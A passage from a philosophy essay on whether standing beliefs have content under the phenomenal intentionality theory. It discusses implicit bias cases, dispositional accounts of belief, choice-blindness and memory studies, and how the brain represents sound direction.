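A better version of the worry concerns contents the sleeper has never considered. She would agree at once that monkeys are heavier than bananas. If being disposed to accept this is enough for belief, she already believes it, along with countless other things she would agree to if asked. We might prefer to say that she would form a new belief when she heard the question. Mendelovici can reply that beliefs take up no room in the head, so having a great many of them is not a problem.

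Mendelovici also defends the account by appealing to control. She argues that if people could have beliefs they in no sense recognised as their own, they could deserve blame for those beliefs. So she denies that people have beliefs they would reject on reflection, even when their conduct suggests otherwise. This argument is not very strong, because she also thinks people are responsible for patterns of thought and action they do not endorse. If so, it is unclear why they could not be responsible for a belief they did not recognise.

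### The threat of a regress

A thought that ascribes a content must have a content itself. If it got that content from a further ascription, that ascription would require another thought, and so on. Mendelovici answers that the content that makes a cashing-out thought an ascription is immediate, so it needs no further ascription. On the phenomenal intentionality theory, this immediate content is phenomenal.

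The same problem arises for attitudes. To ascribe a content is to accept or stipulate something, which is itself to take an attitude, yet Mendelovici holds that people largely ascribe their attitudes to themselves. But someone can make a pen stand for the Pacific Ocean by believing, intending, stipulating or deciding that it does, so an ascription needs only a broadly belief-like or intention-like attitude. Mendelovici thinks conscious thoughts have attitudes of these broad kinds before anyone ascribes more specific ones to them. She later adds that the attitude could instead be the acceptance that comes with representing anything at all.

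These replies deal with ascriptions that people consciously make, but the sleeper is only disposed to make one. Mendelovici has to treat this as a bare disposition, because if it were a standing belief the sleeper had about herself, it would need another ascription to give it content. Mendelovici says that people's tacit acceptance of what a stop sign means may also be only a disposition, but people have actually assigned that meaning to stop signs. The salt shaker example suggests that a disposition may not be enough. If the diners would agree to let the shaker stand for the getaway car, but nobody has proposed this, it does not yet stand for anything.

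Mendelovici can reply that the diners are disposed to give the salt shaker a new meaning, whereas the sleeper is disposed to accept that she already believes monkeys like bananas. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires that the believer can think of a belief as something she already had, which Lina may be unable to do.

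## When conscious judgement and conduct disagree

The sleeper would say that monkeys like bananas if someone woke her, and she brings bananas when she visits the sanctuary. Her judgement and conduct agree, so she has the same belief on every account that attributes one to her. The accounts differ about people who sincerely judge one thing but act as if they believed another.

In a well-known example from Christopher Peacocke (1998), a woman judges, for excellent reasons, that university degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own, but her hiring decisions make it clear that she doesn't really believe this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version about sexism. Helen, who hires engineers, sincerely judges that the sexes are equally able whenever the subject comes up. But she ranks women's applications below equally good ones from men and is surprised when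 a woman solves a hard problem.

### What the two objections attack

Schiller states the dispositional account as the claim that someone believes that p if and only if she has a disposition to judge that p. The disposition is enough for the belief, and nobody has the belief without it.

Peacocke objects that the disposition is not enough for belief. Helen is disposed to judge that the sexes are equally able, but a state that produces the right thoughts is not a belief unless the right behaviour goes with it. According to the encyclopedia, it is also natural to say that such a person has unconscious sexist beliefs. If so, the disposition is not necessary for belief either, since Helen is not disposed to judge that women are less able. But one can accept Peacocke's objection without accepting this further claim, since Helen may have no belief either way and just have bad habits.

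Schiller argues that a disposition to judge something is not necessary for believing it. Tom rides an exercise bike at the gym with his office keys in the cupholder. Afterwards he usually pockets the keys, walks to his office and unlocks the door. Today he forgets the keys. Schiller thinks that as Tom walks to his office, he believes the keys are in his pocket, because he intends to unlock his door and knows he needs the keys to do it. But if someone asked Tom whether he had them, he would realise that he had left them at the gym. So Tom believes something he is not disposed to judge, and he is even disposed to judge the opposite.

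Schiller thinks Tom's conduct is too flexible to be explained by habit. Tom might decide to use a side door that requires a key instead of the front door, which doesn't, or plan to get something from his car because his car key is on the same ring. Schiller also argues that nothing in Tom's psychology distinguishes this walk from an ordinary one with the keys in his pocket, when he plainly believes he has them. This second argument is weaker, because a question about the keys would bring back a memory of the cupholder only when Tom has forgotten them.

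That memory also suggests a better reply for the dispositional account. Schiller assumes that if Tom believes he has his keys, he would judge that he has them if the thought occurred to him. But a disposition can disappear when anyone tests for it. Mark Johnston imagined a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but blushes red whenever someone is about to look at it. Many philosophers would say that it is disposed to look green, although it would look red to anyone who looked. Tom may likewise be disposed to judge that he has his keys until a question makes him remember. Schiller considers a reply of this kind and objects that, in Tom's case, what triggers the disposition also removes it, but it is not clear why that should matter.

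Tom's flexibility helps this reply. If he chooses the side door because he thinks he can open it, he is probably disposed to think "I have my key" while choosing, and this thought need not remind him of the gym. In 2010, Bourget required only that a believer have the thought "upon being suitably prompted in the right conditions". Bourget could say that a question that jogs Tom's memory is the wrong kind of prompt, but he would have to explain which prompts are suitable without relying on what Tom believes. Schiller could stipulate that the thought would jog Tom's memory however it arose. But then it is less obvious that Tom believes his keys are in his pocket, and we might say he has failed to think about them.

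### What the three accounts imply about Helen

In 2010 Bourget said that standing beliefs consist *at least partly* in dispositions to have conscious thoughts. Peacocke's objection does not refute this, because Bourget can say that Helen also needs the right conduct to believe that the sexes are equally able. He later suggested that to believe something is arguably just to be disposed to think it whenever one rationally ought to, which does seem to imply that Helen has the belief. But if she ought to have the thought while she is comparing applications, and it doesn't occur to her then, she does not fully meet this condition. If she has the thought and marks the women down anyway, Bourget has to say that she believes it and acts against it.

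It is hard to show on either version that Helen believes women are less able. She never judges this, although she often thinks that a particular woman seems weak. Bourget might say that a disposition to have many such thoughts amounts to a general belief. He would then have to explain where the general content comes from, since none of the thoughts is general. Her thoughts about individuals might also reflect any of several general beliefs, such as that women are less able, that they are less able at engineering, or that the best engineers resemble the ones she already employs.

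Kriegel's ideal interpreter considers Helen's conduct as well as her thoughts, and so can ascribe to her the belief that women are less able even though she would sincerely deny it. But Kriegel's definition doesn't require this ascription. The interpreter also knows that she consciously judges the opposite, and has to explain why. Since the definition assigns contents to states, the interpreter might find two states in her with opposite contents, or might find the evidence evenly balanced and ascribe neither content. Kriegel expects ties to be extremely rare, but they may not be if many people are like Helen.

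In discussing implicit bias, Mendelovici holds that Helen believes that the sexes are equally able, because on reflection she would accept this as her own view. Helen does not believe that women are less able, because she would reject that claim. Mendelovici allows that Helen may "believe" it in another sense, and calls this a *trait-belief*. A trait-belief is a set of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, and Mendelovici compares it with traits such as kindness and rudeness. It may be useful to describe Helen's dispositions by saying that she acts as if women were less able, but it does not follow that she represents women as less able.

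Representational states may still help explain Helen's conduct. Mendelovici says that a trait-belief *need not* involve representing anything, but that some traits do. Helen may be disposed to think that a particular applicant is not good enough, and this thought has a content. But on Mendelovici's account, we don't need to attribute to Helen a further state with the general content that women are less able.

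The account is less clear if Helen studies her own hiring record and concludes that deep down she believes that women are less able, although she is sure that they are not. She ascribes this content to herself, but it is unclear whether she accepts it as her own in Mendelovici's sense. That could mean accepting that one has the belief or accepting that it is true, and Helen does only the first. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) observes that nobody naturally says "I believe this, but I judge it to be false". Mendelovici could use this to argue that Helen is misdescribing a trait-belief. Tom's case is harder to dismiss, because he can naturally say "I thought I had them on me!" when someone asks about his keys.

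### Schwitzgebel on belief as a cluster of dispositions

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that Helen either has each belief or lacks it. Schwitzgebel denies that there is always a yes-or-no answer. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he argues that to believe something is to match a *stereotype*, by which he means the cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The stereotype includes three kinds of disposition:

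- Behavioural: she is disposed to say that there is beer in the fridge, and to look there when she wants one.
- Phenomenal: she is disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise if she opens the fridge and finds no beer.
- Cognitive: she is disposed to draw conclusions, such as that there is something in the fridge.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. A person with all of the dispositions has the belief and a person with none of them lacks it, but many people are in between.

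A missing disposition does not always count against a belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer a guest a beer, but we still say he believes there is beer in his fridge. His failure to offer it has a special explanation and gives us no reason to expect him to depart from the stereotype more generally. Helen's failures are different because they occur in most of her work.

The main example in Schwitzgebel's later paper is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues vehemently that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, Black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, and her bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.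 He compares her with Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A simple answer may be good enough for some purposes. We can say that Juliet believes the races are equal if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but it is fair to say that she doesn't if one Black student is advising another about whether to take her class.

Other philosophers do give yes-or-no answers. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people like Juliet believe what they judge. Gendler attributes their contrary reactions to *aliefs*, automatic and habitual responses that do not change with the evidence as beliefs do. Marley-Payne says in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that such views are attractive because beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and only speech and conscious thought may seem sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. Schwitzgebel replies that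 habits respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon walks that way after work, sometimes without thinking. He adds that Juliet's sincere judgements may owe more to her politics than to the evidence.

David Hunter takes the opposite view, that people like Juliet believe what their conduct suggests. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that their confidence changes with the situation, so that Juliet is confident of equality in a debate and much less so in the classroom. He later defended this view in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* and proposed two mechanisms for such changes. Schwitzgebel objects that the view leaves open what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. This is a serious problem for an account of standing belief, because at any given time people are not thinking about most of their standing beliefs.

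Schwitzgebel's account avoids both Peacocke's and Schiller's objections because it does not make belief depend on a single disposition. Schiller agrees that an account that includes behavioural dispositions avoids his objection, but he doubts that the phenomenal intentionality theory can easily use in-between belief. One reason for doubt is that Schwitzgebel takes the content of a belief for granted. He starts with the belief that there is beer in the fridge and asks which dispositions people associate with it, without trying to explain where its content comes from.

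A defender of the theory could still combine it with Bourget's account. The conscious thoughts that a person is disposed to have would supply a content, and the whole cluster of her dispositions would determine how fully she believes it. This fits Bourget's minimal functionalism, which leaves open what gives a belief its content. The combined view plausibly explains Helen's belief that the sexes are equally able. Its content comes from her sincere judgements, and her conduct is why she only partly believes it.

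The combined view does less to explain how she could believe that women are less able, because she has no conscious thought that they are. Juliet is an easier case, since Schwitzgebel allows that she may have fleeting racist thoughts that she quickly repudiates. These thoughts could supply the content, and her conduct could then show that she partly believes it. If someone never has such thoughts, a defender of the theory has to find another source for the content, perhaps an ideal interpreter, or deny that the person has a state with that content.

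Schwitzgebel's reasons for counting conduct are partly practical. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that a notion of belief that requires matching behaviour expresses our values better and encourages people to examine themselves. Mendelovici already allows for trait-beliefs, so she could accept this as a recommendation about how to use the word "belief". But accepting it would not settle whether the state behind Helen's conduct represents anything.

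### What implicit measures can show

Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes that people do not report. The most widely used method is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. If Helen is faster when men's names share a key with scientific words than when women's names do, the test scores her as associating science with men.

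Scores on the Implicit Association Test are only weakly related to what people say about themselves. Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Correlation Between the Implicit Association Test and Explicit Self-Report Measures*, found an average correlation of 0.24 across 126 studies, so one measure accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Errors in both measures would lower the correlation, and many people could still have similar results on both. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that most people have attitudes opposed to what they say.

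The test also predicts conduct only weakly, but so does what people say about their own attitudes. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants. When they used implicit and explicit measures together to predict how people treated members of other groups, the standardised coefficients were 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. A coefficient of zero would mean a measure added nothing to the prediction. Results varied greatly between studies.

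These figures give little support to the idea that a test score reveals what someone really believes and would act on. But they do not show that people like Helen are rare, because a typical study measures only a few responses, while philosophers describe her as behaving consistently over a long time and in many situations.

Experiments that change people's scores provide better evidence about causes. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed scores, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Their effects on behaviour were generally trivial, and changes in scores did not explain those effects. If the test measured a state that strongly influences conduct, we would expect changing that state to change conduct too. But most procedures were brief and took place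 in a single session, so the results are weaker evidence about what years of new experience might do.

Some studies cover longer periods, but their findings conflict. Schwitzgebel cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported that implicit prejudice against Black people fell dramatically during Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. He uses it to suggest that Juliet's bias would eventually respond to enough exposure to brilliant Black people. But Schmidt and Nosek (2010) used a much larger online sample and found that implicit racial attitudes barely changed during the campaign and the early part of Obama's presidency.

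These results don't show what Helen's reactions represent, or whether they represent anything. She might sort scientific words faster with men's names because she believes men are better at science, because she knows many people think so, or because one idea makes her think of the other. Bourget, Kriegel and Mendelovici could all accept these scores.

It would be more useful to know how Helen's bias responds to information. Suppose someone tells her that women produced all of her firm's best designs, and she immediately ranks women higher for design jobs but not for other jobs. Kriegel's interpreter would then have a reason to ascribe a fairly specific content to the state behind her rankings. If her rankings changed only after months of practice, the interpreter would have less reason. But Mendelovici could accept the first result and still deny that Helen represents women as less able,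 because on Mendelovici's account responding to information in this way is not enough without self-ascription.

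## Whether a contentful state exists while the belief is not being thought

Helen is a difficult case because her judgement and her conduct conflict. The sleeper's do not, but derivativists and eliminativists such as Strawson still disagree about whether her belief has content while she sleeps. They agree about what she would think if woken and what she would do at the sanctuary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their dispute may be partly about the word "intentional". If it is only about that word, each side could translate the other's claims without changing its own views.

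Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, adopts a test from David Chalmers for disputes that may be merely verbal. We list the roles we want beliefs to play and ask which states can play them, instead of asking what belief is. Chalmers thinks it matters little which of these states we call "belief". Smithies uses the test to ask whether some of these roles require a connection with consciousness, but it also applies to the sleeper. The dispute about her is more than verbal if standing beliefs play a role that they could play only by having content while nobody is thinking them. They might explain what people do without thinking, or give people reasons for other beliefs.

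### Actions without a conscious thought

Suppose the sleeper, now awake, packs for the sanctuary while arguing with her landlord on the phone. She puts bananas in the bag without thinking about monkeys. We would naturally say that she packed them because she believes monkeys like bananas.

Smithies argues that common-sense explanations of action require unconscious beliefs, desires and intentions. Since we ought to believe in whatever our best explanations require, he concludes that these states are real and not just useful fictions. This is an argument against the view that all intentional states are conscious.

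An eliminativist can agree that something real in the person explains the packing but deny that it has content. Mendelovici accepts that it may be helpful to label an internal state "monkeys like bananas" because it tracks monkeys and bananas, or because it plays a part in inferences alongside conscious thoughts, but she denies that the label gives the state a content. Pitt could say the same about the encodings he posits.

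The eliminativist may not even need an internal state for each belief. Owens (2014) argues that when we ascribe mental states to people, we describe their overall dispositions to act, think and feel, and that these descriptions can explain behaviour causally without picking out inner states. Saying that a woman packed bananas because she was disposed to pack bananas is not very informative. But her overall dispositions also include being surprised if a monkey throws a banana back, and packing figs instead if she learns that monkeys prefer them. Describing all these dispositions together helps to explain why she packed bananas.

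A derivativist might reply that these dispositions belong together because they all depend on one content. But Searle and Kriegel had trouble explaining how the content of an unconscious belief could cause anything, and Bourget has the same trouble, because the thought that supplies the content does not occur while she is packing. Whatever in her brain underlies her dispositions moves her hand, as the eliminativist says. A follower of Fodor could give the content of a stored sentence a larger causal role, but only by explaining that content without appealing to experience. So the need to explain action does not seem to give derivativists an advantage over eliminativists.

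### Reasons for other beliefs

The role of standing beliefs in justification is more promising for derivativists. Smithies summarises part of his 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, on The Brains Blog. He holds that beliefs last through dreamless sleep, and that what someone has justification to believe at a given time depends on both her beliefs and her experiences at that time. Suppose the landlord remarks that no animal at the sanctuary eats fruit. The woman seems to have a reason to doubt this even before she thinks about monkeys, and that reason seems to be something she already believes.

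Not all unconscious states provide reasons. Linguists think that speakers unconsciously represent rules of syntax that most of them have never heard of. If someone's considered opinion conflicts with one of these representations, she is not being irrational. Stephen Stich called such representations *subdoxastic* and proposed that they differ from beliefs because they do not combine freely with beliefs in inference. Smithies thinks the important difference is that a belief disposes a person to judge its content consciously. He compares the proposals by imagining someone who believes that if a certain rule of syntax holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken:

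- In one case, she is disposed to judge that the rule holds but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks this is irrational. Her representation of the rule commits her to the conclusion, so it is a belief even though it does not combine with her other beliefs.
- In the other case, she is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that the rule holds. Smithies thinks this is irrational too, because she should not draw the conclusion. Her representation does not commit her to it, so it is not a belief even though it does combine with her beliefs.

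His verdict on the case in which she draws the conclusion can be disputed. A defender of Stich could say that she believes the rule and is right to draw the conclusion, and that her only failing is not acknowledging the rule.

Smithies also argues that a belief can justify other beliefs only if it justifies the person in believing that she has it. If a state she had no access to could justify her in believing that monkeys like bananas, she might also have justification to believe what he calls an "abominable conjunction": monkeys like bananas, and I don't have justification to believe that they do. He thinks nobody could have justification to believe this. In The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021), Gertler objects that Smithies's account explains how people know their own beliefs only if "belief" has a less standard meaning. If Gertler is right, asking about roles does not entirely prevent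 disputes about words.

Smithies does not argue for the phenomenal intentionality theory, because he thinks some unconscious representations have content that does not depend on consciousness. But his claims suggest an argument against eliminativism that he does not put in this form:

1. Only a state with content can justify a belief.
2. Standing beliefs justify other beliefs while nobody is thinking them.
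3. So standing beliefs have content while nobody is thinking them.

Smithies points out that people who generalise from experience rely on far more background information than they can bring to mind while doing so. An eliminativist who denied that standing beliefs justify anything until they produce conscious thoughts would therefore have to accept that many ordinary conclusions have much less support than they seem to have.

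The eliminativist would do better to deny that only a state with content can justify a belief. On this reply, the woman has a reason to doubt her landlord because she is disposed to have a thought that counts against what he said. Similarly, two standing beliefs are inconsistent if the thoughts they would produce contradict each other. We already criticise some dispositions as irrational without supposing that they have content. For example, a tendency to jump to conclusions is irrational but not about anything.

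In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies gives the derivativist a possible response. He used to distinguish conscious judgements from beliefs, but now thinks that feeling convinced of something and being disposed to feel convinced of it are two ways of believing it, because the same rational norms apply to both. For instance, each should fit the person's evidence and her other beliefs. A derivativist could add that if the same norms apply to the feeling and the disposition, they probably have the same content. But the norms might apply to the disposition only because they apply to the feeling, much as a habit of lying is bad because lies are bad. Smithies also admits that the norms differ slightly, since feeling convinced makes it rational to believe that one is now feeling convinced, and merely being disposed to feel convinced does not.

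Mendelovici can accept the whole argument if "content" includes derived content. The woman's belief can then give her a reason to doubt her landlord, and Mendelovici and Bourget disagree here only about whether to call its content intentional. Strawson and Pitt disagree with Bourget more substantially if they think the belief has no content at all. They must then either deny that the belief gives her a reason or explain how a state without content can give her one. Defining "intentional" more carefully would not settle this disagreement.

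### The refrigerator light

Mendelovici points out that, for all introspection shows, people could be wrong to think that their beliefs exist as contentful states while they aren't thinking them. They find such a state whenever they check, just as a child who sees the refrigerator light on every time the door is opened might conclude that it is always on.

To find out by introspection whether she believes that monkeys like bananas, the woman has to consider whether they do, which makes her consciously think that they do. She then observes that thought, not the state she was in before she asked. However often she checks, she never observes a standing belief, so her observations are compatible with there being no belief until she checks. Remembering that she had the same opinion last week does not help, because she would have had to check then too.

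The comparison with a refrigerator light gives us no reason to think that beliefs disappear when people aren't introspecting. Someone can test the light by leaving a camera inside, and psychologists can likewise study what people do and remember without asking them to introspect. Mendelovici doesn't think people are under the illusion either, but she holds that people have beliefs they aren't thinking only by ascribing those beliefs to themselves. On this view, the woman's disposition to accept the belief as her own is enough for her to have it.

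The disposition persists while the belief is not being thought, just as a refrigerator's wiring is still there when the light is off. Eliminativists and derivativists can both accept this, so the comparison does not favour either side. But both could be wrong about how stable the disposition is. If what people accept depends mostly on how someone asks them, they may have fewer standing beliefs than they suppose.

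### Choice blindness

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when someone secretly switches what they chose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, and some explained their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this failure *choice blindness*.

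Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked people to rate their agreement with statements on a paper survey, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When the participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of the opinion they had just given.

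In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed people during a Swedish general election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then altered people's answers so that the overall score placed them in the opposite camp. The participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of them accepted the overall score. Afterwards, as many as 48 per cent were willing to consider switching coalitions.

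Later studies reproduced some of these results but not others:

- Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given arguments for the altered answers. The researchers tested 140 people and then replicated the findings with another 232.
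- Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American Voters*, altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to make them more moderate. In a study of 136 people, 94 per cent accepted the altered ratings as their own, and an online study of 498 people gave similar results.
- Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, also found choice blindness in Argentina, but voting intentions did not change. People were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

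None of these psychologists applies the results to the phenomenal intentionality theory, and doing so requires an inference. Suppose a man says he supports a fuel tax and, a few minutes later, argues sincerely against it because he thinks he said he opposed it. It may be unclear which view he was disposed to take before anyone asked. Bourget might then have to say that the man had no definite belief about the tax, and Mendelovici that the content the man ascribed to himself was indeterminate. This would reduce the number of standing beliefs people have, but it would not show that the rest lack content.

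The experiments also do not show that the man had no view to begin with. He may have trusted the survey more than his memory, or been reluctant to contradict the experimenter. The lower confidence in the Argentine study suggests that people's original attitudes still had some effect. The experiments involved opinions and preferences, on which people may be undecided. It would be much more surprising if the woman accepted an altered answer that monkeys never eat bananas.

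### Chater's argument and the evidence from memory

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, draws a much more general conclusion in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people's brains improvise answers to questions, and that people mistake these answers for reports of something that was already there. In his view, they have no store of hidden beliefs and desires to consult.

Chater argues partly from vision. In some reading experiments, a computer tracks a person's eyes and displays words only near the point where she is looking, with meaningless letters everywhere else. She seems to see a whole page of text because there are words wherever she looks. Chater thinks beliefs seem to be there all along for a similar reason, an idea very close to Mendelovici's comparison with a refrigerator light. He also cites choice blindness as evidence that people readily make up reasons for choices they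 never made.

But Chater holds that the brain builds new thoughts out of traces of earlier ones, so it stores something even if it stores no beliefs. The woman's brain might keep traces of her afternoons at the sanctuary and use them to produce the thought that monkeys like bananas whenever she needs it. This would leave Bourget's account mostly intact, though that is again an inference and not Chater's own claim. Bourget needs her to be reliably disposed to have the thought, whether her brain retrieves it or constructs it. Chater's argument is a greater threat to Fodor's view that beliefs are stored sentences.

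The brain could also store some beliefs and construct others. Conscious Entities (2016), in a report of Tim Crane's views on how many beliefs a person has, describes a common proposal that the brain stores a core set and quickly infers the rest, such as the belief that some houses are bigger than others.

There is good evidence that people can keep specific information for decades without using it. In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore*, Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then stayed about the same for up to thirty years, and they could still use much of it after fifty. This would be hard to explain if their brains made up the answers without relying on something specific and lasting. Still, Chater could attribute the results to traces of earlier lessons,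 and remembering what a Spanish word means differs from having a political opinion.

Political opinions may also be more stable than answers to individual questions suggest. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that much of the apparent instability in American voters' views came from measurement error in single questions. When they averaged many questions about the same broad issue, people's positions were much more stable over time. A person could therefore have a lasting general outlook but improvise her answer to a particular question. She could then still accept a reversed answer in a choice-blindness experiment.

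An experiment on mice provides more direct evidence that a memory can persist when the animal cannot recall it. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015, *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*) gave mice electric shocks in a particular box and labelled brain cells that were active at the time. A drug then disrupted the memory's consolidation. Back in the box, these mice froze much less than untreated mice did. But they did freeze when the researchers used light to activate the labelled cells, so something specific to the experience had survived.

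The researchers do not discuss whether this surviving structure has its content because of conscious experience. An eliminativist can treat it as an encoding with no content. A derivativist who applied Searle's account to the mice could say that the drug had only blocked the structure's power to produce a conscious memory of the box. But this assumes that activating the cells produces such a memory, which the mice's freezing does not establish.

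## Subpersonal representation in cognitive science

The structure that survived in the mice's brains began with something that happened to them in the box, but cognitive scientists also posit many internal representations that have no connection with anything the person could remember or think. These are harder for the phenomenal intentionality theory to explain than standing beliefs, which people can bring to mind. The moderate thesis is false if even one of these representations is really about something and experience does nothing to make it so.

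### How the brain locates a sound

Suppose a phone rings in front of a woman and to her right. The sound reaches her right ear slightly before her left, because her left ear is further away. Unless the phone is very close, the extra distance is roughly *d* sin *θ*, where *d* is the distance between her ears and *θ* is the angle between the phone and straight ahead. Dividing by the speed of sound, *c*, gives the delay:

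delay = *d* sin *θ* / *c*

If her ears are 0.2 metres apart, sound travels at 343 metres per second and the angle is 30 degrees, the extra distance is 0.1 metres and the delay is about 0.29 milliseconds. This formula ignores how sound bends round the head. A formula for a spherical head gives about 0.30 milliseconds, so the simpler one is close enough here.

The woman does not experience this delay. She hears a single ring to her right. But her brain is very sensitive to the delay. In good conditions, people can detect a change in it of about 10 millionths of a second, which corresponds to a shift in direction of about one degree for a sound almost straight ahead.

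Some neurons in the brainstem receive signals from both ears, and their activity depends on the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that each of these neurons responds most when the signals from the two ears reach it together, and that the signals take longer to reach some neurons than others. If the right ear's signal takes 0.29 milliseconds longer than the left ear's to reach a certain neuron, that neuron will respond most to sounds that reach the right ear 0.29 milliseconds before the left. Barn owls have an arrangement much like this. Researchers disagree about whether mammals do too, or whether their brains instead compare the activity of two large groups of neurons. To keep the example simple, suppose the woman has neurons of the kind Jeffress described.

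### What the word "representation" adds

We could describe all this without mentioning representation. The delay makes certain neurons fire, their firing affects other neurons, and eventually muscles turn the woman's head 30 degrees to the right.

Scientists have reasons for saying more than this. The neurons' activity depends reliably on the delay, and therefore on where the phone is. This dependence alone is not enough for representation, since the temperature of her ears depends reliably on the weather and nobody thinks her ears represent the weather. But her brain also uses the neurons' activity to turn her head toward the phone, and this usually works because the activity occurs when sounds come from that direction.

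The same neurons also fire if headphones play a click in her right ear 0.29 milliseconds before her left. She may then turn towards a place where nothing made a sound, even though no part of her brain has broken down. If we say that the neurons represent a sound at 30 degrees, we can explain both why turning her head usually helps her find the source and why it doesn't help this time.

Some philosophers object to talking about the brain in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, that only a person, not a brain, can evaluate or discriminate things. But a scientist can say that some neurons represent a direction without saying that the neurons hear anything. The woman hears the phone, and the neurons help explain how she does it.

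### Delay or direction

The neurons' activity could represent the delay or the direction of the sound. The two normally vary together, so we need unusual cases to tell which one the activity represents. Under water, for example, sound travels at about 1,480 metres per second, and a source 30 degrees from straight ahead produces a delay of only 0.068 milliseconds. In air, a source at about 7 degrees would produce the same delay. The table assumes that the woman's brain always treats a delay as if the sound had travelled through air from a source in front of her.

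| Case | If the content is the delay | If the content is the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Phone at 30 degrees, in air | Correct: 0.29 ms | Correct: 30 degrees |
| Headphones with a 0.29 ms delay | Correct: 0.29 ms | Wrong: there is no source at 30 degrees |
| Phone behind her, at 150 degrees | Correct: 0.29 ms | Wrong: 30 degrees instead of 150 |
| Source at 30 degrees, under water | Correct: 0.068 ms | Wrong: 7 degrees instead of 30 |
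| Phone at 30 degrees, but nerve damage slows the left ear's signal by 0.1 ms | Wrong: 0.39 ms instead of 0.29 | Wrong: 42 degrees instead of 30 |

If the neurons represent the delay, they misrepresent it only when something has gone wrong inside her, but if they represent the direction, they can misrepresent it even when they are working perfectly. The direction reading also needs refinement, because a phone at 30 degrees and one at 150 degrees produce the same delay. People tell front from back partly by moving their heads and partly by how the outer ear changes the sound. So perhaps these neurons represent only that the sound comes from one of several directions.

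When the woman was a child and her ears were only 0.15 metres apart, a sound at 30 degrees produced a delay of 0.22 milliseconds. As her head grew, her brain had to adjust so that longer delays produced the same turn of the head. This is some evidence that the states that control the turn represent direction. But a neuron that responds most to a delay of 0.29 milliseconds may have done so all along. Perhaps earlier stages represent delays and later ones represent directions, although it is not obvious where the change would happen.

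This matters to the phenomenal intentionality theory because the woman experiences the phone as being to her right. If the neurons represent direction, they help cause an experience with roughly the same content, and a derivativist could say they get their content from it. If they represent the delay, the derivativist has no such experience to appeal to. Someone who has studied acoustics can consciously think about a delay of 0.29 milliseconds, but the neurons do not dispose the woman to have that thought.

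### What Neander, Shea and Egan require

In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini defends the view that intentional mental states are internal representations with suitable functional roles and contents. He names Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea among the many philosophers who have developed versions of this view.

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander appeals to biological functions. Roughly, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state, and the system's functions are what natural selection favoured it for doing. The phone's position and the delay both help to cause the neurons' activity, so Neander chooses between them by asking which one the system responds to *by* responding to the other. The auditory system responds to a sound's direction by responding to the delay, but not the other way round.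 Her theory therefore seems to imply that the neurons represent direction.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea starts from outcomes that a system can produce in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to stabilise. Turning towards sounds is a plausible example. On his theory, a state can represent a condition by carrying information about it, if this directly explains how the system produces the outcome. The woman's head turns the right way because the neurons' activity correlates with the direction of the sound. That activity also correlates with the delay, but this helps only because the delay correlates with the direction. So Shea's theory also favours direction as the content, at least for the states that control the turn. Because he counts learning as well as evolution, the adjustments her brain made as she grew can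 help to determine the content.

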